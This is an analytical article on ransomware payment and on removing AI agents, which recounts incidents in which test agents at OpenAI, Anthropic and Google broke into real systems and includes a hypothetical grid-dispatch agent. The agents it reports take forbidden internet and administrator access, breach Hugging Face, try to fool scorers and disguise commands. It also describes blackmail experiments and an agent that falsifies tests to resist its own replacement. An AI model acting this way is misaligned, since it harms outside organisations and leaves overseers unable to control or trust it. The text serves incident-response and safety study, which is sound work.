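UnitedHealth CEO Andrew Witty decided to pay the ransom, saying his priority was to protect people's health information. He confirmed the $22 million payment at a Senate hearing, as reported in The Record's *UnitedHealth CEO confirms company paid $22 million ransom in heated Senate hearing*. The money appears to have reached the ransomware group BlackCat on 1 March. Two days later, the affiliate who said he had carried out the break-in complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat had kept his share. He said he still had the data.

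BlackCat paid its affiliates 60–90% of each ransom, so it gained roughly $13–20 million by keeping the whole ransom for itself. This ruined its reputation, but it had little further use for one. The FBI had infiltrated the group and seized its website in December, and BlackCat now announced that it was closing. Such police pressure makes a gang less trustworthy, which hurts victims who are paying at the time but gives later victims a reason to refuse.

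UnitedHealth had also paid for a promise from people who did not control all the copies of the data. About a month later, SecurityWeek reported, another group called RansomHub demanded a ransom for the same four terabytes and said former BlackCat affiliates were joining it. Somebody posted 22 screenshots, allegedly of stolen files, for about a week, and DataBreaches said it had captured other leaked data. The breach affected about 192.7 million people, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

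The company also had to rebuild its systems despite paying the ransom. The attack had locked Change's backups, which Witty told senators was the root cause of the slow recovery, according to The Record. Staff and outside experts replaced thousands of laptops, changed credentials and built a new data-centre network. By 7 March, six days after the payment, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the service could process claims again. But the rebuilding had begun on the first day, and Witty's written testimony does not mention a decryption key. By 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, payment processing was still at 86% of its earlier level. Senators at the hearing thought even this account was too optimistic, and one put the backlog of claims at more than $14 billion.

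### To pay or to refuse

A ransom can look small to an individual victim. The attack was expected to cut UnitedHealth's profit that year by as much as $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* (2024). A $22 million payment would be worthwhile if it reduced that loss by 1.4%. Patients and suppliers who need the service would also benefit, and a hospital may have to consider lives as well as money.

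Paying has a poor record, though. Colonial Pipeline's decryption tool only partly worked. Ireland's health service got its key free and still needed 130 days to restore its servers, so even a working key may save less time than managers expect. A few large cases cannot establish a success rate, especially since they leave out victims who paid, recovered and kept quiet. They do show that a victim who pays should keep rebuilding as if it had not paid.

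Paying a ransom also harms people who have no say in the decision. Criminals collected more than $1 billion in ransoms in 2023, by an estimate Witty cited, and that money helps finance further attacks. TechRepublic's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Affects Over 100 Million People* reports that the American government has considered banning payments. Brian Krebs, who runs Krebs on Security, suggested that the Treasury could achieve much the same by identifying and sanctioning every known group, though it would need far more staff. A ban would weaken the motive for attacks if criminals believed that victims would obey it. But some victims might pay secretly, and a government would find it hard to enforce the ban while a hospital was turning ambulances away.

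The case for refusing to pay is strongest when the criminals offer only a promise to delete stolen data, because the victim can never check that they did. Paying for a decryption key is easier to defend if the operator has no clean copy of its data, has tested the key on sample files and faces serious harm within days. Offline backups would usually make the key unnecessary, but they don't help with stolen data. Change Healthcare held records going back to 2012 on 211 million patients, and the thieves could not have taken any records it had already deleted.

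## AI agents in live infrastructure: the 2026 incidents

The AI agents that entered real organisations' systems in 2026 were taking cybersecurity tests, in which AI developers measure how well their models can break into computers. Testers typically set a target, such as a hidden piece of text to retrieve, and switch off some of the safeguards in the models customers use. In each case the agents went beyond the limits their testers had intended. None held infrastructure hostage or demanded anything for leaving, but people had to discover the intrusions, remove the agents and, at OpenAI, deal with their return.

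### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each agent in its own sealed environment but let them all download software from one shared internal service. OpenAI reports that on 12 May, an agent that could not get a file left a note on that service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board.

By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through the service. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around then, but the tests continued. On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator accounts. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

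The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control.

Their response would have been appropriate for a human intruder. On 5 July they took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. By early on 6 July they had a rebuilt copy running, with the known routes blocked and the old shared password withdrawn from new tests. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July.

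### The message board comes back

Just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach the internet. By that afternoon they had a new message board on it.

OpenAI mentions no account or program that survived from the old server. Unlike a human intruder who loses a server, the agents did not need to find a way back in, because OpenAI, the defender, launched new agents whenever a test began, each with a computer, access to the shared service and the same kind of task. Cleaning the server could not work for long while the process that launched the agents kept running.

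The scale of the activity made a return likely. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with an impossible task started the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

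Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving messages for the others. A test with 20,000 agents would still have an 86% chance of including at least one such agent, and one is enough if the others can read its messages.

The clean-up also left the model unchanged, and rebuilding a server does not remove habits a model learned in training. The agents that built the new board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for exchanging information through improvised channels, which probably made them more likely to do it again.

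Stopping the tests on 5 July would have prevented the return for as long as the tests stayed off. Staff had seen the agents exchanging messages in May and June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance.

### Inside Hugging Face

Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

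Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions, while METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR's team read the agents' reasoning, but there was so much of it that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to damage Hugging Face.

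On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in public view and posted them to the board. The next day, agents first ran commands on the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users. It took them less than 13 hours to get from one data-processing program to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 of these programs and copied four private collections of source code. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part.

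Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion that week, when an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals. Staff closed the flaws the agents had used, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Some of those footholds would have survived a simpler clean-up. InfoQ (2026), relaying Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the agents had put self-restarting programs on 11 machines.

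Responders also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but these refused to process the attackers' commands because their safety filters could not distinguish responders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

Neither company reports that the agents got back into Hugging Face after 13 July. But the attack was already winding down, so this is weaker evidence of a good removal than it would be against an adversary still trying to return. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish.

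### The second clean-up

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems. Agents running on a different internal model had found a stolen key in the shared service's storage, along with code for using it, and made themselves administrators again. Earlier agents had stolen the key on 13 July and left it there. A foothold can therefore outlast the agent that created it and help another agent, even one built on a different model.

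The same day, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials to disable the tool, but they evidently could have gained access to it.

Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they shut down six programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts and blocked ExploitGym from running. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

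This time the company dealt with the source of the agents as well as the servers. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the model files. On 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. They had missed it at first even though the company owned the models, the computers and the records.

The response on 20 July came 55 days after the first observed internet access. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which checks agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what to look for. Staff had also received warnings in May and June, but the tests continued.

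Agents' own records may also be unreliable evidence. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its commands, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately saw. These two statements are hard to fully reconcile. It is safer to keep a copy of the records out of the adversary's reach, as with a compromised router's logs.

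### Agents that found the door open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations during testing. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found the three incidents by the next day. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but Irregular, an outside company that ran the tests, had left a connection open by mistake.

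The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. Its written reasoning raised the possibility that this was a real attack, then concluded that everything was simulated.
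- An internal research model broke into one company, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. It revised that view in a later, fuller assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. It also became less optimistic about the model that had stopped. When researchers reran that model from points in the original transcript, it kept attacking in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

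The first review also missed a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic discovered the incident in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and found a set that the original search had left out.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This search is much better evidence than the first, but it began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would be less likely to find harm an agent did inside a network it had permission to use.

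Google's case is less well documented, and the company has published no technical report. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), citing Google's statements to Reuters and the Guardian, reports that Gemini models entered three organisations' systems in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases, but it did so only after getting in. Three cases are also too few to show that Gemini stops reliably, since a model that stopped only half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three.

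Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and that the incident involved several customers. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about a test with the same mistake. One testing company's error can affect several developers, much as one infected tax program affected Maersk and other firms.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a test.

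| Incident | When the agents acted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, 24 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, August |
| Google | May | Irregular, which gave notice in late July |
| AISI | July | AISI's security team, 28 July |

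The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had focused on other uses of its models, and that it generally checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Anthropic paused its tests and installed a monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

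Blocking an agent's actions seems more dependable than reading its explanations for them. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but that a newer monitor, which reviews written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's because it also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

### Experiments with threats

The fear that an AI agent might hold a system hostage comes more from experiments Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers put models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and a death the model could have prevented.

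The tests were highly artificial. The people and companies were fictional, and the researchers had shown the model a damaging secret while leaving it few other ways to avoid replacement. The results show that models could make a threat under those conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent running a real water plant would do so.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company says newer models no longer show the behaviour, which it attributes to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

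A model may score well partly because it recognises the test. Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025 because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like evaluations. In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the company said it did not trust the model's behaviour in those scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

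In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated. Anthropic later rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. That is an improvement, but it does not show what they would do in a real control room that they mistook for a test.

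### Missing precautions or a new adversary

Security specialists disagree about how much these incidents changed. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames poor governance. Ben Bernstein, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, traced the incident to researchers who had given the models roughly 200 impossible tasks.

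There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic's and Google's models didn't need a sophisticated escape because someone had left the internet connection open. OpenAI staff could have stopped the test on 27 June. The company also found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could drop more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software its customers use.

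OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and considers it a major change in the threat. The company has an interest in stressing novelty, since facing an unprecedented adversary excuses a breach better than ignoring an alert does. But others also see something new. SANS argues that most response plans assume an attacker who pauses between stages, tires of failure and leaves genuine evidence, and that these agents did none of those things. The agents also found previously unknown flaws and shared what they learned with hundreds of other agents.

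Much of the disagreement depends on whether one considers OpenAI's position or Hugging Face's. OpenAI controlled the tests, so its obvious remedy was better precautions, and the agents' speed mattered less than the weeks in which nobody stopped them. Hugging Face, which had no control over the tests, could have fixed its own flaws sooner, but once the agents were in, its staff had less than 13 hours, over a weekend, before the intrusion spread from one program to several groups of machines.

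## Removing an AI agent that runs critical systems

If an AI agent runs an operator's equipment, removing the agent also removes the skill that keeps the service going. This makes it harder to remove than a human intruder, because the people who run the system can carry on once the intruder has gone. Hugging Face could also remove the agents that broke in without losing anything it needed, because they did no work for the company.

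### A dispatch agent that resists replacement

Imagine a company that balances electricity supply and demand for a region that uses 10,000 megawatts. It does this by telling each power station how much to produce as demand changes, a job called dispatch. Two years ago the company gave the job to an AI agent, and most of its human dispatchers have since retired or taken other jobs.

The company now wants to install a newer model. The agent reports that the replacement has failed its tests, but an engineer discovers that the agent altered the results. She also finds an account the agent created for itself and a copy of its instructions on a backup server. The agent has made no threat, and the power is still on. Nobody has reported a real case like this, and all the figures for this one are invented.

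If the agent stopped, the power would stay on at first. Automatic equipment at the power stations corrects small imbalances within seconds, but this uses up spare capacity. If the stations already running could produce another 600 megawatts, for example, the spare capacity would last half an hour on a winter morning, when demand rises by 1,200 megawatts an hour, and three hours at night, when demand may rise by only 200 megawatts an hour. An overloaded line or a breakdown could shorten either period.

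The company therefore needs people who can dispatch power stations by hand before it does anything else. They don't have to be as good as the agent. If the region spends $10 million a day on fuel, and a cautious schedule that keeps extra stations running costs 8% more, the company pays an additional $24 million a month, which is probably far less than a regional blackout would cost.

### What responders have to find

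An agent can return through some things that responders would not look for after a human intrusion.

| What to find | In the dispatch case | What happens if responders miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | The dispatch agent and any helpers it started, for example to forecast demand | A copy with a working login carries on |
| Model files | Files on the company's servers, in its backups or at the developer | Somebody, or another program, can start a new copy |
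| Credentials | Control-room keys, accounts the agent created and permissions it passed to other services | Another program or agent can use them |
| Memory | Notes, saved conversations and documents the agent searches | A new model may read them and continue the old plan |
| Scheduled jobs | Nightly tasks and the service that restarts the agent after a crash | They bring the agent back |
| Programs and settings the agent wrote | Dispatch scripts, alarm limits and firewall rules | They keep working with no model running |

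Robert Saul, who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services' customers with security incidents, wants organisations to make part of this list beforehand. In a presentation to NIST, he said organisations should catalogue each system's keys, service accounts and delegated permissions, and work out what they can isolate without breaking production (Saul, 2026).

A partial clean-up can fail even when each step works. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers an agent with a hidden instruction that a later message activates. The instruction could be in the model, its memory, a plug-in or a startup file. Replacing the model would not remove a malicious plug-in, and deleting the message would not clear the memory. Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of such an attack, but Matsuoka found no public record, up to early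 August 2026, of a complete one.

The model files are the most conspicuous item in the table, but they may be the hardest for an agent to smuggle out. A terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection, so a monitor that measures outgoing traffic has a fair chance of detecting the transfer. Large models also need specialised chips to run. Responders should guard the model files but worry more about the agent's notes. A page of notes and a stolen key take up almost no space, and an agent running on a different model may be able to use them, as happened at OpenAI.

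### Choosing the moment

The waiting-time model still helps, though the company now has a different reason to wait. Removing the agent on the first morning could eliminate every foothold and still cause a blackout. The company issued most of the agent's credentials itself, so it can search for them faster than it could for a human intruder's. Bringing back retired dispatchers and testing a manual schedule will probably take longer than that search, so the removal date will often depend on when they are finished.

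An agent whose job includes reading email, calendars and maintenance tickets may well notice the search. Responders have to keep their plans off every system it can reach, which may mean meeting in person and writing on paper. They can practise manual dispatch as part of a winter storm drill, which reveals little about their plans.

An AI agent's speed makes any step it can see riskier. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 60,000 actions a week, and it can respond to a cancelled password before anyone can make a phone call. Cancelling accounts one at a time works badly against human intruders and would probably fail completely against an agent. Staff need a tested script that carries out all the visible steps within seconds.

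They also cannot prepare indefinitely. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found that developers' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. The company could set its own thresholds. For example, an attempt by the agent to reach the protection relays might justify switching to manual dispatch immediately, even if the retired staff had practised only once.

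### Separating the agent from the grid

The company needs a barrier between the agent and the power stations, where the agent's decisions become instructions. An isolation point designed to keep out intruders from the internet would not help, because the agent is already behind it.

A grid operator can first put people between the agent and the equipment it controls. The agent still proposes a schedule, but it loses the credentials to send one, and a dispatcher checks each instruction before passing it on. This takes away the agent's authority while keeping its skill available for a while. A separate, conventional program can check that supply matches demand and that no line is overloaded.

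Those checks would catch a crude attack but might miss a schedule that stayed within every limit and still left the region short of spare capacity before a cold evening. Tired dispatchers may also start approving whatever appears on the screen. The arrangement is therefore useful for a few days, while staff relearn the job, but becomes less safe as they come to rely on it.

The agent would also notice the change. A company that thinks the agent may retaliate should skip this stage and go straight to manual dispatch.

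### Who can stop it

If a developer hosts the model, the company's computers send each request to the developer's data centre and wait for an answer. The developer can refuse the requests, which stops every copy on its service at once, including copies the company never found. There is no comparable way to stop a human intruder.

If the developer stops the model, the agent's scripts and scheduled jobs on the company's machines would keep running, and the agent may have obtained a key to another developer's model. The company also has to be able to reach someone at the developer with the authority to act, even at 3 a.m. The developer could also stop the model for its own reasons, perhaps after an incident at another customer, just as demand is rising, so the company needs manual dispatch ready for that case too.

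If the model runs on the company's own machines, staff can cut the power without asking anybody. Matsuoka points out that a local model with no network connection cannot contact the outside world by itself. But no developer can stop a copy that has already left. Somani and colleagues add that openly available models are harder to monitor, because people can modify and run them with little oversight.

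A hosted agent is easier to stop than a local one but harder to confine. Hosting also requires a permanent connection to the developer, so a control room that cut its vital systems off from the internet to deal with an ordinary intruder would also lose its AI dispatcher.

Either way, the order of removal matters:

1. People take over dispatch at a quiet hour.
2. Staff stop the services that start new copies of the agent.
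3. They cancel its credentials and open sessions, and the developer blocks its requests.
4. They freeze the running copies and save their memory for investigators.
5. They disable any scheduled job or program that nobody can account for.

The script should run the second, third and fourth steps at almost the same time. If staff froze the running copies first, the restart service would replace them, much as new tests kept supplying agents after OpenAI had cleaned the server.

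Several agents that exchange messages are harder to clean than one. In a worked example by Matsuoka, two kinds of agent pass a malicious instruction around. Neither kind could keep it going alone, because each infected agent would infect fewer than one other of its own kind on average. When the two kinds also infect each other, the combined growth factor is 1.09, so the instruction spreads. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store lowers the factor to 0.38, and the spread dies out. The numbers are illustrative, but the example suggests that the company should cut the links between its dispatch agent and, say, its maintenance agent before cleaning either.

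### Rebuilding after two years of changes

The last copy of the dispatch software that the agent certainly did not alter is two years old. The region has since added power stations and power lines, which the agent recorded in the same settings where it may have hidden other changes.

If the agent changed 20 settings a day for two years, it made 14,600 changes. At ten minutes each, ten engineers would need six working weeks to review them. Comparing the old copy of the settings with the current one is quicker, because the engineers can skip changes that were later reversed or overwritten. If 3,000 settings still differ, the same engineers could finish in a little over a week. The agent's programs would take longer to review, and rewriting the most important ones may be safer.

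Reinstalling the same model would bring back the same tendencies, since they come from its training. The company could choose a different model, but it shouldn't give that model the old agent's memory in bulk. Some of the old agent's notes will be valuable, such as which power station starts slowly in cold weather. Engineers can copy the facts they are able to check and leave the rest.

The replacement should then produce schedules for several weeks without sending them, while people compare its choices with their own. An engineer would test a new pump controller the same way, but the test is weaker for a dispatch agent, which has to handle many more conditions. The agent might behave well for a month of ordinary weather and badly in its first ice storm.

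### Triggers nobody meant to set

An agent could write a program like Davis Lu's, which did its damage when his employer disabled his account. Removing the agent is more likely to cause the same kind of damage by accident. Over two years, other programs may have come to depend on the agent's regular messages, and some might shut down or fall back to a bad default when the messages stop.

The precautions against human saboteurs, such as copying the settings first and testing the removal on an isolated copy, also work well against an AI agent. But staff will have far more code to search than Eaton's engineers did, because the agent may have written most of it.

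San Francisco jailed Terry Childs and waited for him to hand over the passwords. Responders cannot do that with an AI agent, but they can run many copies of it in a sealed simulation, tell each one that the company is about to replace it, and watch what happens. If one copy in 50 sets off a hidden program, responders have found a trigger without endangering the grid. If none does, they have learned less, since a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

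### Using one AI to watch another

Responders facing an agent this fast will want their own AI tools. If those tools use the same model as the agent, they may make the same mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors would have accepted Mythos 5's false argument that a real attack was a simulation.

Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 0.25% of harmful actions. If each misses half of the actions the other misses, they will both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. Also, if the developer stops the model for the whole company, the responders' tools may stop too.

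METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because people could not read so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The power company has an advantage over these developers because it can also check an agent's work against physical measurements. It can use a conventional program to compare line loads with their limits, which avoids the risk that an AI monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent.

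### The October 2026 practices

The closest thing to official instructions is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

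The document defines "super intelligence agents" as AI systems that take in information and act by themselves towards a specified goal, so the dispatch agent would qualify. Its false test report would probably count as a "control incident", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The agencies give unauthorised control of physical equipment as one example.

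If an agent acts on instructions an attacker planted, the agencies count those actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction makes sense for assigning causes afterwards. During the incident, though, the company may not know whether an attacker is involved, and it would have to take away the agent's authority either way.

The agencies want organisations to write a shutdown policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, enforce it automatically, and build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. Johnson reports that they also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once briefed on the risks.

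This suits a laboratory, where stopping a test loses little except time, but an automatic stop at 7 a.m. in January could black out the region. A power company's automatic response would instead have to remove the agent's authority and hand dispatch to a simpler program or a person. Waiting for an executive also makes more sense before restarting the agent than before stopping it, because a grid on manual dispatch can usually wait until morning.

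Under the practices, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. OpenAI's experience in July supports this, since its agents were back on the internet about two days after it rebuilt the server. In the dispatch case, the company could sensibly check whether staff had dealt with every row of the table above, whether they could explain how the agent altered the test results, and whether the same trick would now fail. An outside auditor could repeat the last of these checks. The company would have little reason to hurry if its manual schedule was working.

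Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask organisations to open a channel for reports from outsiders, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly, but these are voluntary requests to whoever runs the agent. Hugging Face had to find, remove and investigate the agents in its systems before it knew whose they were, so a developer's good intentions would have been little help during those days. A hospital that lost power because of the dispatch agent would be in much the same position. The criticism is fair, and a companion guide for victims would be a reasonable answer.

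### Containment and neutralization

The practices offer little guidance on an agent that has spread beyond its operator. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) addresses the extreme case, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly.

He divides the response into containment, which cuts the AI system off from the infrastructure it needs, and neutralization, which eliminates the threat before anyone lifts the containment. The system may survive containment, so reconnecting the networks without neutralizing it would bring back the original threat. This is close to the distinction between containing and removing a human intruder, though the two cases differ in how much might have to stay switched off in the meantime.

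Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by the disruption they cause:

- **Class 0** goes no further than a single facility, for example by isolating one data centre.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, such as groups of data centres or national networks.
- **Class 2** shuts down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, and could affect billions of people.

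He proposes using a class of measure only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause. Class 0 is appropriate for the dispatch agent as long as it stays on the company's machines. Class 2 would be absurd, because it would cut off the electricity, which is the harm the company fears. It could make sense only if the agent had spread far enough to threaten something much worse than a blackout.

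He also recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. Automated systems that push one another into a runaway failure need circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. An AI system that is working against its operators needs measures that escalate in stages and stay in place until somebody verifies that the threat is gone. If a circuit breaker fails, he wants it to disconnect. On a grid, that should mean cutting off the agent's authority while leaving the generators connected.

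Neutralizing the agent is the harder half of the task. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the agent when it finds reports that the emergency is ending. He concedes that such an agent might run very slowly. Leaving the networks off or replacing the equipment would neutralize it, but the losses would be enormous.

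The framework is useful for thinking about proportion, but it leaves out how to detect such an incident or verify what is happening, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. This gap is serious because he says a Class 2 shutdown requires extremely confident verification. He also hopes that credible plans would deter an AI system from trying to take control. That could work on a system that weighs its chances over a long period, but OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score, and a national shutdown plan would probably have made no difference to them.

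### Measures on a global scale

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options that the United States could use alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. The paper, published by the American research organisation RAND, finds none of them reliable.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. One explosion would produce a field strong enough to do this over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulse might damage the power grid more than the AI. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

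Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread, but the network has many alternative routes and no single owner, and essential services depend on it. The remaining option is to release another AI, which might hunt the rogue system or multiply quickly and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. Vermeer regards these tools as speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it, thinks a hunting AI would probably need as much freedom as its target.

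Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. These are the measures a power company could use, but they work only before an agent has spread. His pessimism about the global options is a good reason to act while the agent is still in one building.

RAND also ran a simulated crisis four times, with 11 to 14 participants each time, including current and former American officials (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The participants first heard that a cyber-attack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

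Before they knew the cause, participants could not settle on a response, because a Chinese attack seemed to call for military preparations and a rogue AI for rapid cooperation with China. In all four runs they wanted to shut down specific machines but did not know which ones or how, and they asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure. People in one group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone network they would need to organise a response.

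RAND assumed in its scenario that the agents had already spread, and a two-hour discussion cannot test whether a shutdown would work. The exercise is better evidence of what officials lack. A regional power company could fill some of those gaps now by listing which of its machines an agent controls and how to stop each one by hand.

### Bargaining with an agent

In the exercise, the AI never communicated, and participants wanted to know its goal before they tried to talk to it. Suppose the dispatch agent instead offers to leave quietly if the company agrees not to delete it, and says the region will otherwise lose power.

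The company could offer to keep the model files in storage, let a copy run in a sealed environment, or let the agent finish a task. These are small concessions compared with a blackout. In return, the agent could list its footholds and disarm any trigger. But while people who bargain with criminals know that the criminals want money, nobody can be sure that an agent wants to survive just because it has asked to. It may be repeating a pattern from its training data, or pursuing some assigned goal that replacement would interrupt.

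The agent may also be bluffing, because a long blackout would eventually stop its own computers unless it has a copy elsewhere. But being shut down might not deter an agent that cares only about its score on some task.

The agent's promise, like an extortionist's, is believable only as far as staff can check it. They can only estimate how complete its list of footholds is, by comparing it with a list of their own that they have kept secret. Suppose staff have already found 30 footholds and the agent lists 40, with 24 on both lists. The agent has disclosed 80% of the footholds they knew about. If it disclosed the same share of the others, its 40 are 80% of a total of 50. The two lists together cover 46, so about four are still missing.

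That estimate is probably too low, because an agent that wanted to keep a few footholds would choose ones it thought nobody had found. The six known footholds the agent left out are a more useful result, because they are a reason not to trust the rest of the offer.

The company's promise not to delete the agent is no easier to believe. Once the agent gives up its last foothold, it cannot stop the company from deleting it, and it probably could not go to court. Trading in small steps helps with the early exchanges, but no later exchange protects the last one. The company could give the model files to an independent body that has publicly agreed to keep them. A record of keeping such promises to earlier models would also help, if the agent had reliable information about it.

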